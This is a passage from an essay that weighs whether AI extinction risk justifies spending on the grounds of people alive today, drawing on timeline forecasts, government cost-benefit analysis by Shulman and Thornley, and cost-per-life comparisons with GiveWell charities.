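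Both numbers multiplied here are assumptions, and the second is much less certain. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no estimate of the chance that AI will wipe us out rests on a validated model or method. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence and ignore the number. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises an expert panel that forecasts AI progress. But while forecasters can check predictions of when AI will gain some capability every few months, nobody can check a probability of extinction against a record of past extinctions, and this problem directly affects the 7.9%.

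This weakens any calculation that depends on the exact figure. It is less of a problem when calculating the threshold at which the conclusion would change, because readers can judge whether the true value is likely to be above or below it.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Cotra had moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 by the time Yglesias wrote, and the range of expert opinion has since widened in both directions. The AI Futures Project is at the fast end. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research within about two years. One milestone the group tracks is the "automated coder", which exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to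 mid-2028. The main reason was that new models could complete longer programming tasks in tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities.

In August the same three forecasters added two more methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the revenue of AI companies, but their dates hardly moved (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

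By November they no longer thought so. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In August even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the group warned that it had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors. Lifland, who in 2022 had tested the argument from present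 lives and found it inadequate, moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

Some sympathetic readers thought the group had gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that people were treating a real possibility as the expected course of events. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the fast forecasts rest on the wrong evidence. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* contrasts test results with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff actually give to AI. Real work is messier than the tests, and the tasks AI can finish reliably are much shorter. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply.

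Forecasters who don't specialise in AI safety expect later dates. In July 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the median date if that happens. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%). The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, since AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

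Forecasters who expected slower progress have the worse recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. This is a good reason to move the institute's dates slightly earlier, but a weaker reason to accept 2027, because a forecaster can be too slow over 18 months and still be right that the last few human skills will take decades to automate.

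### Which ages, and which dates

The calculation for the 30-year-old needs the chance that dangerous AI arrives within ten years, by late 2036. None of the forecasts gives exactly that number, so the three used here are assumptions: 10% for someone who follows the institute's experts, 60% for someone who follows Metaculus, and 90% for someone who follows the AI Futures Project. The table shows how likely AI would have to be to kill everyone, once it arrived, for the risk of dying from it to equal the risk from all other causes combined over the ten years. The risks from other causes are rounded from the American life tables.

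| Age now | Ordinary risk of death in ten years | Match if arrival is 10% likely | Match if arrival is 60% likely | Match if arrival is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2% | 20% | 3% | 2% |
| 50 | 6% | 60% | 10% | 7% |
| 70 | 25% | impossible | 42% | 28% |

With Carlsmith's figure of about 8%, a 30-year-old is more likely to die from AI than from ordinary causes on the middle and fast forecasts. For a 50-year-old, this is true only on the fast forecast, and narrowly. It isn't true for a 70-year-old on any forecast. At the July author's own rough guess of 25%, AI is the larger danger to the 30-year-old even on the slow forecast, while the 70-year-old is still slightly more likely to die of ordinary causes. At Nanda's minimum of 1%, AI is never the largest danger to anyone in the table, though with a 90% chance of arrival it would still be several times as dangerous as road accidents.

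All these figures probably overstate the risk within the ten years, because they assume that people die as soon as the technology arrives. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date on which AI reaches some ability, the date on which people lose the power to change course, and the date on which everyone is "actually and physically dead". The gaps between these dates could be short or long. When Lifland wrote in November that he feared humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean something much milder. A reader who has the milder meaning in mind should use a smaller number for the second input, since some people could survive a loss of control.

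A later catastrophe also takes fewer years of life from each person now alive, and the difference depends on age. The next table uses the same American life tables to estimate the average number of years each person would lose at three possible dates, allowing for the chance of dying of something else first.

| Age now | Everyone dies in 2030 | Everyone dies in 2040 | Everyone dies in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
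| 30 | 45 years | 35 years | 25 years |
| 50 | 26 years | 17 years | 9 years |
| 70 | 11 years | 4 years | under 1 year |

Alexander had addressed his warning to people under about 50. That age limit made sense with a median date of 2052, since only about three in five Americans who are 50 now will live to 80. On the AI Futures forecasts, no age limit is needed, because nine in ten of today's 70-year-olds will still be alive in 2030. If the institute's experts are closer to the truth, the argument from personal risk keeps more than half its force for a 30-year-old but loses nearly all of it for a 70-year-old.

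Alexander's warning, however, was about "you and everyone you know", which for a 70-year-old includes younger people. Half the people in the world are under about 31. A child who is ten today will be 34 in 2050, with most of their life ahead, and someone with no interest in unborn generations can care a great deal about that child. Under the slow forecasts, therefore, the argument gives older people a reason to worry about other people's survival rather than their own.

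## A government cost-benefit case that counts only present people

Governments usually decide whether to spend money on a danger by comparing the cost of a measure with the value of the lives it would save. American agencies have done this for road safety and air pollution for decades. Carl Shulman sketched the idea of applying this comparison to catastrophes in a 2021 interview, then worked it out with Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They posted a first version of their paper, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, on the EA Forum in March 2023 and published it as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). It concludes that governments should do much more about nuclear war, pandemics and AI "even if future generations do not matter at all".

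They count "global catastrophes", which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. This includes disasters from which humanity would recover, and excludes a permanent AI dictatorship that killed nobody.

### One American's risk

Most of the probabilities come from Ord. Over the next hundred years, he gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI (a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120, times a 20% chance that it leads to disaster), 3% for engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the total risk over the century is about 17%. If the risk is constant over time, that is about 1.85% per decade.

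If a catastrophe kills five billion of fewer than nine billion people, any given person has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. That makes each American's risk of dying this way about 1.03% over the decade, or roughly 1% after allowing for those who will die of something else first. Shulman and Thornley put this at about ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

The three figures don't measure the same thing. Ord's 10% for AI, like Carlsmith's 7.9%, covers loss of control as well as death, so it overstates the risk of death. His 3% for pandemics understates that risk because it leaves out plagues that would kill five billion people without ending humanity's prospects. The nuclear figure assumes a full-scale war would starve billions of people outside the countries fighting it, which some climate scientists dispute.

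Spreading the risk evenly also matters for AI, where it gives a ten-year risk of about 1%. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the worst danger might be more than a decade away, but forecasts have since moved earlier. Multiplying Ord's 20% by the three chances assumed earlier that dangerous AI arrives by late 2036 (10%, 60% and 90%) gives a ten-year risk from AI alone of 2%, 12% or 18%, if disaster follows soon after arrival.

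### What a small cut in the risk is worth

Shulman and Thornley list measures the US government could fund: better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control work, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

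They price the cut using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum that governments use to price small reductions in many people's risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Their payments would total $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $7 million. Economists estimate what people would pay by asking them, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a central figure of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

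The calculation uses the bottom of that range.

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points (0.1 × 5/9).
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Agencies value future benefits less than present ones. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at once and that the benefit arrives only after ten years, and they apply the highest standard discount rate, 7% a year:

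$$\frac{\$1.27\ \text{trillion}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646\ \text{billion}.$$

5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, which leaves about $517 billion.

The benefit to people alive today is therefore larger than the $400 billion cost. Each American would contribute about $1,200 on average for a reduction in risk worth about $1,600 to them.

Shulman and Thornley think these inputs are too cautious and also give a version with less cautious ones. In the table, the inputs change one at a time.

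| Inputs | Benefit per dollar, all Americans | Benefit per dollar, Americans alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious version | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points instead of 0.1 | 8 | 6.5 |
| VSL of $11.8 million instead of $7 million | 14 | 11 |
| Discount rate of 3% instead of 7% | 20 | 16 |

The last row is their ratio of "over 20", which includes people born during the decade. Counting only people alive today gives a ratio nearer 16. More importantly, changing the assumed effect of the package multiplies the ratio by five, while the other two changes together multiply it by about two and a half.

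### Where the 0.1 point comes from

None of the dollar figures uses Ord's 17%. Shulman and Thornley multiply by the reduction in risk, which they estimate directly, and the whole result depends on that estimate. They say a full defence would need more space than the chapter allows, so they illustrate it with an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025. The worlds differ in everything we are uncertain about, and each possibility appears in proportion to the evidence for it. They claim that their package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. They call this "a low bar" and find it plausible that the package clears it.

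The illustration makes a tiny probability easier to picture, but it isn't evidence that the probability is right. Ord's estimates provide a check. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about one-eighteenth of a 1.85% risk, so a reader who accepts Ord's numbers need only believe that spending $400 billion would remove one-eighteenth of the risk. A reader who thinks the risk is ten times smaller would have to believe that the same spending would remove more than half of it. The preferred figure of 0.5 percentage points is over a quarter of the risk even on Ord's numbers, and the only support Shulman and Thornley give for it is the phrase "in our judgment".

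The margin for error in the cautious version is small. The package breaks even for Americans now alive if it cuts the risk by 0.077 percentage points. The result also depends on valuing lives rather than years of life. Health economists often value a year of healthy life at a fixed sum, and in a footnote Shulman and Thornley try $100,000 a year. The benefit to all Americans then comes to $412 billion, barely above the $400 billion budget. If 80% of that goes to people already alive, their share is about $330 billion, which is less than the budget but slightly more than the $320 billion that the listed items add up to.

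### AI taken alone

That $320 billion comes from another footnote, and its breakdown changes how the result applies to AI. The risks in the table below are Ord's figures spread evenly over ten decades.

| Danger | Cost over ten years | Share of cost | Risk this decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | about $300 billion | 94% | 0.3% |
| Nuclear war | up to $10 billion | 3% | 0.5% |
| AI | up to $10 billion | 3% | 1.05% |

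Nearly all the money would go to the smallest of the three risks. Shulman and Thornley separately defend that spending with an argument that doesn't depend on unprecedented disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. There has been no comparable AI disaster on which to base such an estimate.

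The case for the AI spending is nevertheless much stronger than the case for the whole package, because the AI spending costs so little. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to Americans now alive, then $10 billion of spending breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.002 points, which is a one in 50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A cut of that size would remove about 1/540 of the risk in the table. Even if Ord's estimate for AI were a hundred times too high, the spending would break even if it removed a fifth of the smaller risk.

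The weak point is the $10 billion figure. Shulman and Thornley say only that AI safety and governance "might cost up to" that much, and they don't say how much the spending would reduce the risk. They have in mind research on making powerful systems do what people intend, understanding what happens inside them, and designing rules and institutions. So the argument supports a research budget of about $1 billion a year, roughly $3 per American. It doesn't settle whether to slow AI down, which would also delay any benefits that AI brings to people alive today. That delay is central to Bostrom's 2026 model.

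Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, also gave no weight to future generations and arrived at far larger sums for AI alone. His draft *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (March 2025) models a typical person who can give up some consumption to reduce a one-off risk of extinction about ten years away. His central case assumes a 1% risk, half of which spending cannot remove, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Valuing a life at $10 million, he finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across ten million runs of the model with randomly chosen inputs, such as a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

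These shares are hard to reconcile with the value of life Jones starts from. At $85,000 of GDP per person, spending 15.8% a year for ten years comes to about $134,000 each. In his model, this lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, and at $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The draft appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. With consistent units, the first dollar spent in his central case would return about 40 cents, so the best choice would be to spend nothing.

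Jones's simpler opening calculation is sound as an upper limit. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person, and removing part of that risk is worth the same fraction of $100,000. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. That would be about $300 billion a year, or 300 times Shulman and Thornley's allowance for AI. Over ten years it would cost each American about $9,000, so to be worthwhile it would have to remove about a tenth of a 1% risk. Spending on that scale may well do so, but nobody has shown that it would.

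Jones also compares the AI risk with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He warns against relying on the comparison, since few people think that response was ideal. The episode does show that people will make large sacrifices over a risk of less than 1%, at least when they can see others dying of it.

Growiec and Prettner go further in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), calculating that a government maximising welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even at the very low probability suggested by the AI scientist Yann LeCun. Their calculation covers an infinite future, so it includes people not yet born and falls outside the present-generation case. It also compares a risky future with a perfectly safe one, so it estimates the value of complete safety but not how much safety a given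 amount of spending would buy.

### Why longtermism overshoots

Shulman and Thornley think the usual longtermist argument is a bad guide for governments because it "overshoots". If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, even a tiny cut in extinction risk would justify almost any burden on present people. They therefore intend their own case as more than an extra argument for the same spending.

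A one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction saves an expected 330 Americans now living, a benefit of about $2.3 billion at $7 million per life. If we count Greaves and MacAskill's $10^{14}$ future people, the same cut saves an expected 100 million lives, worth $700 trillion at the same price, or about six times the world's annual output. Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against counting future people and then applying a price that governments set for saving present ones.

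Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a strong longtermist government might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even a slight danger. It could build remote or underground colonies whose residents would be permanently isolated and trained to rebuild civilisation. To fund this, it would raise taxes, especially on consumption, and cut programmes with little effect on existential risk, such as Social Security, much medical care, parks and the arts. Voters would remove such a government, so Shulman and Thornley call the policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it.

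By contrast, cost-benefit analysis limits what governments ask of people to roughly what those people would pay for their own safety. It is also familiar, because presidents since Reagan have required agencies to use it for major regulations. But much of the package is spending, which Congress can approve without a cost-benefit test, so the package departs further from existing practice than Shulman and Thornley suggest.

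Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little if governments counted only present people, because a government that funded every measure that passed this cost-benefit test would cut existential risk "by almost as much" as a strong longtermist one. The best measures against AI and pandemics are already cheap enough to pass, and each measure reduces the benefit of adding others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity's future, giving a 1% risk overall. Safer research might halve the first chance and wastewater monitoring the second. Either one alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever is added second removes only a quarter of a point. Once a government has funded the cheap measures, the expensive ones therefore reduce risk by less.

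The reasoning is sensible, but "almost as much" is a guess. Shulman and Thornley illustrate it with a graph that isn't to scale and places each measure only provisionally. Even a small gap in risk matters greatly to a longtermist, since a tenth of a percentage point is worth 100 billion lives on the $10^{14}$ estimate. Their argument also depends on the costly measures being the less effective ones. If the most effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe were a long delay that made people now alive poorer or led to some of their deaths, cost-benefit analysis might reject it while a strong longtermist would insist on it, and the gap between the policies would be large.

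### Refuges and other goods for the far future

Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for measures that do almost nothing for present people but a lot for humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge, a large, well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe. It would save only a small fraction of the people now alive, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a few thousand survivors could restart civilisation, a refuge might turn an existential catastrophe into one from which humanity eventually recovers.

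Their solution is to count citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what citizens would pay for the sake of their moral commitments. The Justice Department did this in justifying a rule on access to public buildings, citing what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could then try to raise that average by persuading people, as environmentalists did.

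The $5 is an example, not a survey result, and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate what a refuge would cost. Refuges are also less useful against an AI takeover than against a plague or a nuclear winter, because survivors who left the shelter would still have the AI to deal with when they tried to rebuild.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should keep to this compromise in private lobbying as well as in public, even after governments have funded everything that passes the test. They worry that people who suspect longtermists of wanting to sacrifice the present will shut them out of politics, which would leave both present and future people worse off.

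### Ord's objections

Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, replied at length to the first version of their paper. He welcomed the attempt and agreed that concern for people alive today could justify substantial spending, but he doubted that their calculation quite showed this. He argued that the package only just passed the cost-benefit test, so if some parts were better value than others, the worst parts would fail it. He added that officials dislike basing large budgets on guesses about how far a programme will cut an unprecedented risk.

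He added that the case would be much weaker for smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and its government values a statistical life at roughly £2 million. If Britain alone paid for the whole package, the benefit under the cautious inputs would be around $50 billion, against a cost of $400 billion. The AI item, at $10 billion, would still pass easily.

Thornley replied that he and Shulman had deliberately chosen cautious inputs, and that countries could share the cost. He also wrote a new paragraph with more realistic figures, and the published chapter gives a benefit-to-cost ratio of over 20. Ord accepted that sharing the cost would help, but noted that nations often fail to reach agreements even when all of them would gain.

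Ord's moral objection was that Shulman and Thornley had left out most of the reasons people have for avoiding extinction. In *The Precipice* he gives several besides the deaths of present people and the loss of future ones. One is that some ten thousand generations have built up and handed on what we have, and we would be the ones to break the chain. Ord links this to Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. Another is that a civilisation that gambles with its own survival is reckless, much as a person can be. We may also be the only intelligent life in the universe, in which case nobody else could understand or appreciate it.

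Someone moved by any of these has a reason to spend more than cost-benefit analysis justifies, but Ord saw no reason why such a person must spend too much. Believing that people matter equally whenever they live no more requires vast sacrifices from the present generation than believing that they matter equally wherever they are born. A longtermist can accept limits on what governments may force people to give up. Ord had proposed raising world spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, with perhaps 1% of world output as a longer-term target.

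Thornley conceded that such arguments don't overshoot. He and Shulman were criticizing the best-known longtermist argument, which relies on the size of the future. He objected that the other arguments don't show a government where to stop, because they don't specify how much a measure must cut the risk per billion dollars to be worth funding. That is a fair objection to Ord's 1%, which sounds sensible but isn't based on a calculation. But the cost-benefit rule gets its precision from the VSL, and the effect of the spending is as uncertain as before.

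Ord also doubted that the calculation would move anyone outside the civil service. Officials who must apply cost-benefit tests may care about them, but he thought the tests often bore or even repel voters and politicians, while the fate of future generations can inspire people. He also saw nothing undemocratic in leaders appealing to moral reasons that the public had not yet accepted, as those who ended slavery had done.

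Thornley answered that he and Shulman were proposing a rule for what governments should fund, and that campaigners could use any arguments that helped win the funding, including longtermist ones. Ord then thought they were "not too far apart". They still differed over the size of the budget. The package would cost the United States about 0.15% of its GDP a year, and Ord's longer-term target for the world is more than six times that share.

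## The reply that ranking AI risk first still depends on future people

Under its own rule, the US government should pay up to about $7 million to save an American life. A donor who doesn't mind where people live has far cheaper options, because malaria programmes save a child's life for a few thousand dollars. In August 2022, Eli Lifland applied this stricter standard to work on existential risk in a reply to posts by Nanda, Alexander and others. He found it suspicious that someone who values future people as much as present ones and someone who gives them no weight would both end up working on the same problem.

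He concluded that if only people alive today count, existential-risk work is roughly as cost-effective as global health, animal welfare and the prevention of lesser catastrophes. It would still be worth doing, but not clearly first. The arithmetic needs one formula:

$$\text{cost per present life} = \frac{\text{money spent}}{\text{cut in the risk} \times \text{people alive}}$$

Cutting the chance that everyone dies by 0.01 percentage points saves an expected 800,000 of the 8 billion people now living (0.0001 × 8 billion). If the reduction costs $100 million, that is $125 per life, and at $1 billion it is $1,250. Lifland compared these figures with others, including one from GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save the most lives per dollar.

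| Type of work | Cost per present life (or equivalent) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 | A proposed price of $100 million to $1 billion per 0.01 points |
| AI risk | $375 | An old estimate by 80,000 Hours, with Ord's 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 | A forum estimate that it does ten times as much good as global health |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 | A published cost estimate, lowered about a hundredfold |
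| Nuclear war | $1,250 | A 40% chance of war within a century, killing five billion |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell |

The AI row starts from a guess that another $100 million a year could cut AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed 30 years of spending and read the 1% as a share of the existing risk, so $3 billion would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk and save 8 million people. If the 1% meant a full percentage point, the cost per life saved would fall from $375 to $37.50.

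The pandemic row is looser still. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that $250 billion would remove 1% of the extinction risk from biology. With Ord's 3% risk, that saves 2.4 million people at about $104,000 each, more than twenty times GiveWell's cost per life. Lifland lowered this to $1,000 because Millett and Snyder-Beattie had called their estimate conservative, and because the same spending would prevent deaths in smaller pandemics. For nuclear war, he said he was assuming the same difficulty as for pandemics, but he used $25 billion for each 1% of the risk removed. Using the original $250 billion would give $12,500 per life. Applying his pandemic discount to that figure would lower it to about $120 and make reducing the risk of nuclear war the cheapest option of all.

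The figure in the animal row depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts. One reader, who weighted it heavily, put campaigns for better conditions at 10,000 times GiveWell's value. Another pointed out that farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so reforms mostly help birds that do not exist yet. A donor who counts only beings already alive would have to remove that row.

Lifland called AI work and GiveWell's charities roughly equal, although AI work is twelve times cheaper in the table. He explained in a footnote that he meant within a factor of 10 to 100, because the estimates were so fragile. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of the field, also doubted that being "merely 4-20X better" was a decisive argument.

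### A price somebody was willing to pay

The figure in the top row comes from *.01% Fund* (2022), in which Linch, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, suggested a fund for projects at that price. One reader of Lifland's post objected that Linch had named a price worth paying without showing that any projects were available at that price. Similarly, proposing that GiveWell back programmes that save a life for $500 would not create any such programmes.

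The origin of the number supports this. In *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe?* (2021), Linch described working backwards from a project that funders had come to support without important new evidence. A friend had reached a similar answer by dividing all the money available in effective altruism by the remaining existential risk, then allowing for later projects being less effective. By the friend's method, the price per life would double if the donors became twice as rich, even though no project had got any worse. The donors at that time included Sam Bankman-Fried, who lost his fortune a year later.

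Linch's question also covered any event that permanently destroys more than half the value of the future, which need not kill anybody now alive. The proposed fund was mainly for problems other than AI, for which Linch thought it was clearer what would help. In September 2022 Linch called the estimates "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust", and thought the true cost was more likely to be higher than lower.

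*What does good look like for longtermism* reports that other people's answers clustered around $1 billion per 0.01 points, at the expensive end of Lifland's range. In January 2021, Ajeya Cotra had given a much higher figure, $200 trillion per world saved, as a conservative bar for Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants. That is $20 billion per 0.01 points, or $25,000 per present life, which is between five and six times GiveWell's price.

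*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) estimates the effect of the work itself in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of doom. A reader's calculation beneath it uses 31 microdooms for the career of a median safety researcher. Counting only people alive today, that would save about 248,000 lives, at $40 per life even if the career cost $10 million. A range of $40 to $25,000 per life could support almost any conclusion about how safety work compares with malaria charities.

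Linch still thought it unsurprising that existential-risk work might do better than GiveWell's programmes. GiveWell's founders had looked for programmes with strong evidence, and people who accept weaker evidence and stranger projects have more to choose from. It was unclear how much to discount an estimate for lack of rigour. GiveWell's figures rest on years of research, while Linch's came largely from "an afternoon of relatively clear thinking".

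### What the next dollar buys

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with Lifland that putting existential risk first probably depends on caring about future people, but for a different reason. A year earlier he had calculated that removing a percentage point of risk for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's best charities. (At 8 billion people, $234 billion per point is about $3,000 per life.) He thought the world might remove the first point for $10 billion, or $125 per life, but that another might cost $100 billion or more. Todd expected the world to spend at least tens of billions on these risks over the coming decades. A new donor's money would add to that spending, and he guessed that returns at that level would be 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion.

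If the first billion saves lives at $125 each, the later money saves them at $1,250 to $12,500, and GiveWell's cost per life saved falls within that range. Lifland was less sure about AI, because the field was so young that there might be no easy early wins to use up, and because he didn't know whether past efforts, apart from recruiting people, had done more good than harm. A commenter replying to him guessed that returns were logarithmic, so each doubling of total spending cuts risk by the same amount. A dollar added to a field ten times larger would then cut risk by a tenth as much.

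Funding for the field has since grown very fast. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* that spending in 2017 was about $9 million. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave roughly $566 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both of the bulletin's totals count some money twice, and the 2026 total includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has allotted to catastrophic risks in general and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Neither total includes what AI companies spend on safety teams. Even so, grantmakers' giving over these two years will come close to the $3 billion that Lifland spread over thirty years.

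If returns are logarithmic, a dollar added in 2026 does less than a third as much as one added in 2025. If Lifland's estimate of $375 per life was right when the field spent $100 million a year, the cost would be about $6,900 per life when it spends $1.85 billion.

The cost of saving a life through GiveWell's top charities has hardly changed. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average for 2022 to 2024 at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 for bednets. GiveWell's returns also diminish. It reports that its average grant in 2025 was about 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while the minimum it would generally consider was 8 times.

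The logarithmic rule assumes that only the amount of money changes, which is doubtful here. Safety researchers can now run experiments on the systems that cause concern, whereas in 2017 they had nothing resembling them. The field's biggest funder still called it "profoundly underfunded" in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, and estimated that it could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants it makes with its main donor's money. The foundation was appealing for co-funders, but it has also seen more of the available projects than anyone else.

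At $4,500 per life, the $1.85 billion for 2026 would save about 411,000 people if spent on global health. To save as many people alive today, the same sum in AI safety grants would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points, or one in 19,500. That is one part in 2,000 of the risk for someone who puts it at 10%, which seems modest, but a twentieth for someone who puts it at 0.1%, which is a lot to expect from one year of grants. This compares averages, so it doesn't show whether the last grant is as good as the rest.

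### The living grow old

Another reader pointed out that Lifland's figures give a death in 2090 the same weight as a death in 2030, although people alive today would lose far fewer years of life in the later catastrophe.

Gregory Lewis measured the benefit in years of life in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He gave each of the 7.6 billion people then alive another 32.5 years, the gap between an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, and that spending $1 billion every year would remove a hundredth of it. His model gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, ranging from $1,500 to $26,000. He considered that better value than extra health care in rich countries but worse than the best global health programmes. He added that the same spending ten years later would be worth less, because some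 of the people who counted would have died.

Lifland's price for AI comes to about $12 per year of life, and Lewis's price is hundreds of times higher. Both use the same ethics. Lewis assumed a tenth of the risk that Lifland did, and assumed that removing a hundredth of it would cost $100 billion instead of $3 billion. Those two assumptions alone account for a factor of about 330.

A simple model gives the size of the ageing correction. Suppose that the ages of people now alive run evenly from 0 to 80, and that anyone who escapes disaster dies at 80. They have 40 years left on average. A catastrophe $T$ years from now finds a fraction $(80-T)/80$ of them still living, with an average of $(80-T)/2$ years to go, so the loss per person alive today is

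$$\frac{(80-T)^2}{160}\ \text{years}.$$

The loss is 40 years if the catastrophe comes now, about 31 if it comes in ten years and under 16 if it comes in thirty. The table averages this loss over three periods, with catastrophe equally likely in every year of a given period, and then adjusts Lifland's AI figure to match.

| The danger falls evenly over | Average loss per person now alive | Share of 40 years | Lifland's $375 becomes |
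|---|---|---|---|
| The next 100 years | 11 years | 27% | about $1,400 |
| The next 30 years | 27 years | 67% | about $560 |
| The next 10 years | 35 years | 88% | about $430 |

Spreading the risk over a century makes each life nearly four times as expensive to save. If the danger lies within the next decade, ageing adds only about 14% to the cost. This objection is therefore much weaker for anyone who accepts the shorter timelines that have appeared since 2022. Ageing still matters in the comparison with GiveWell, whose programmes mostly save children under five with some 60 years ahead of them. Adjusting for that multiplies the AI prices by another 1.5, which raises the bottom row to about $640.

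Short timelines also reduce the value of a bednet, since a child saved from malaria this year may die with everyone else in 2036. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* accounts for this in its comparison, though its author has since admitted that some of the input figures were wrong. The effect is small unless extinction is likely. If there is a 10% chance that everyone dies in the next ten years, a child with 60 years ahead loses about 9% of those years in expectation.

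### Alexander's answer

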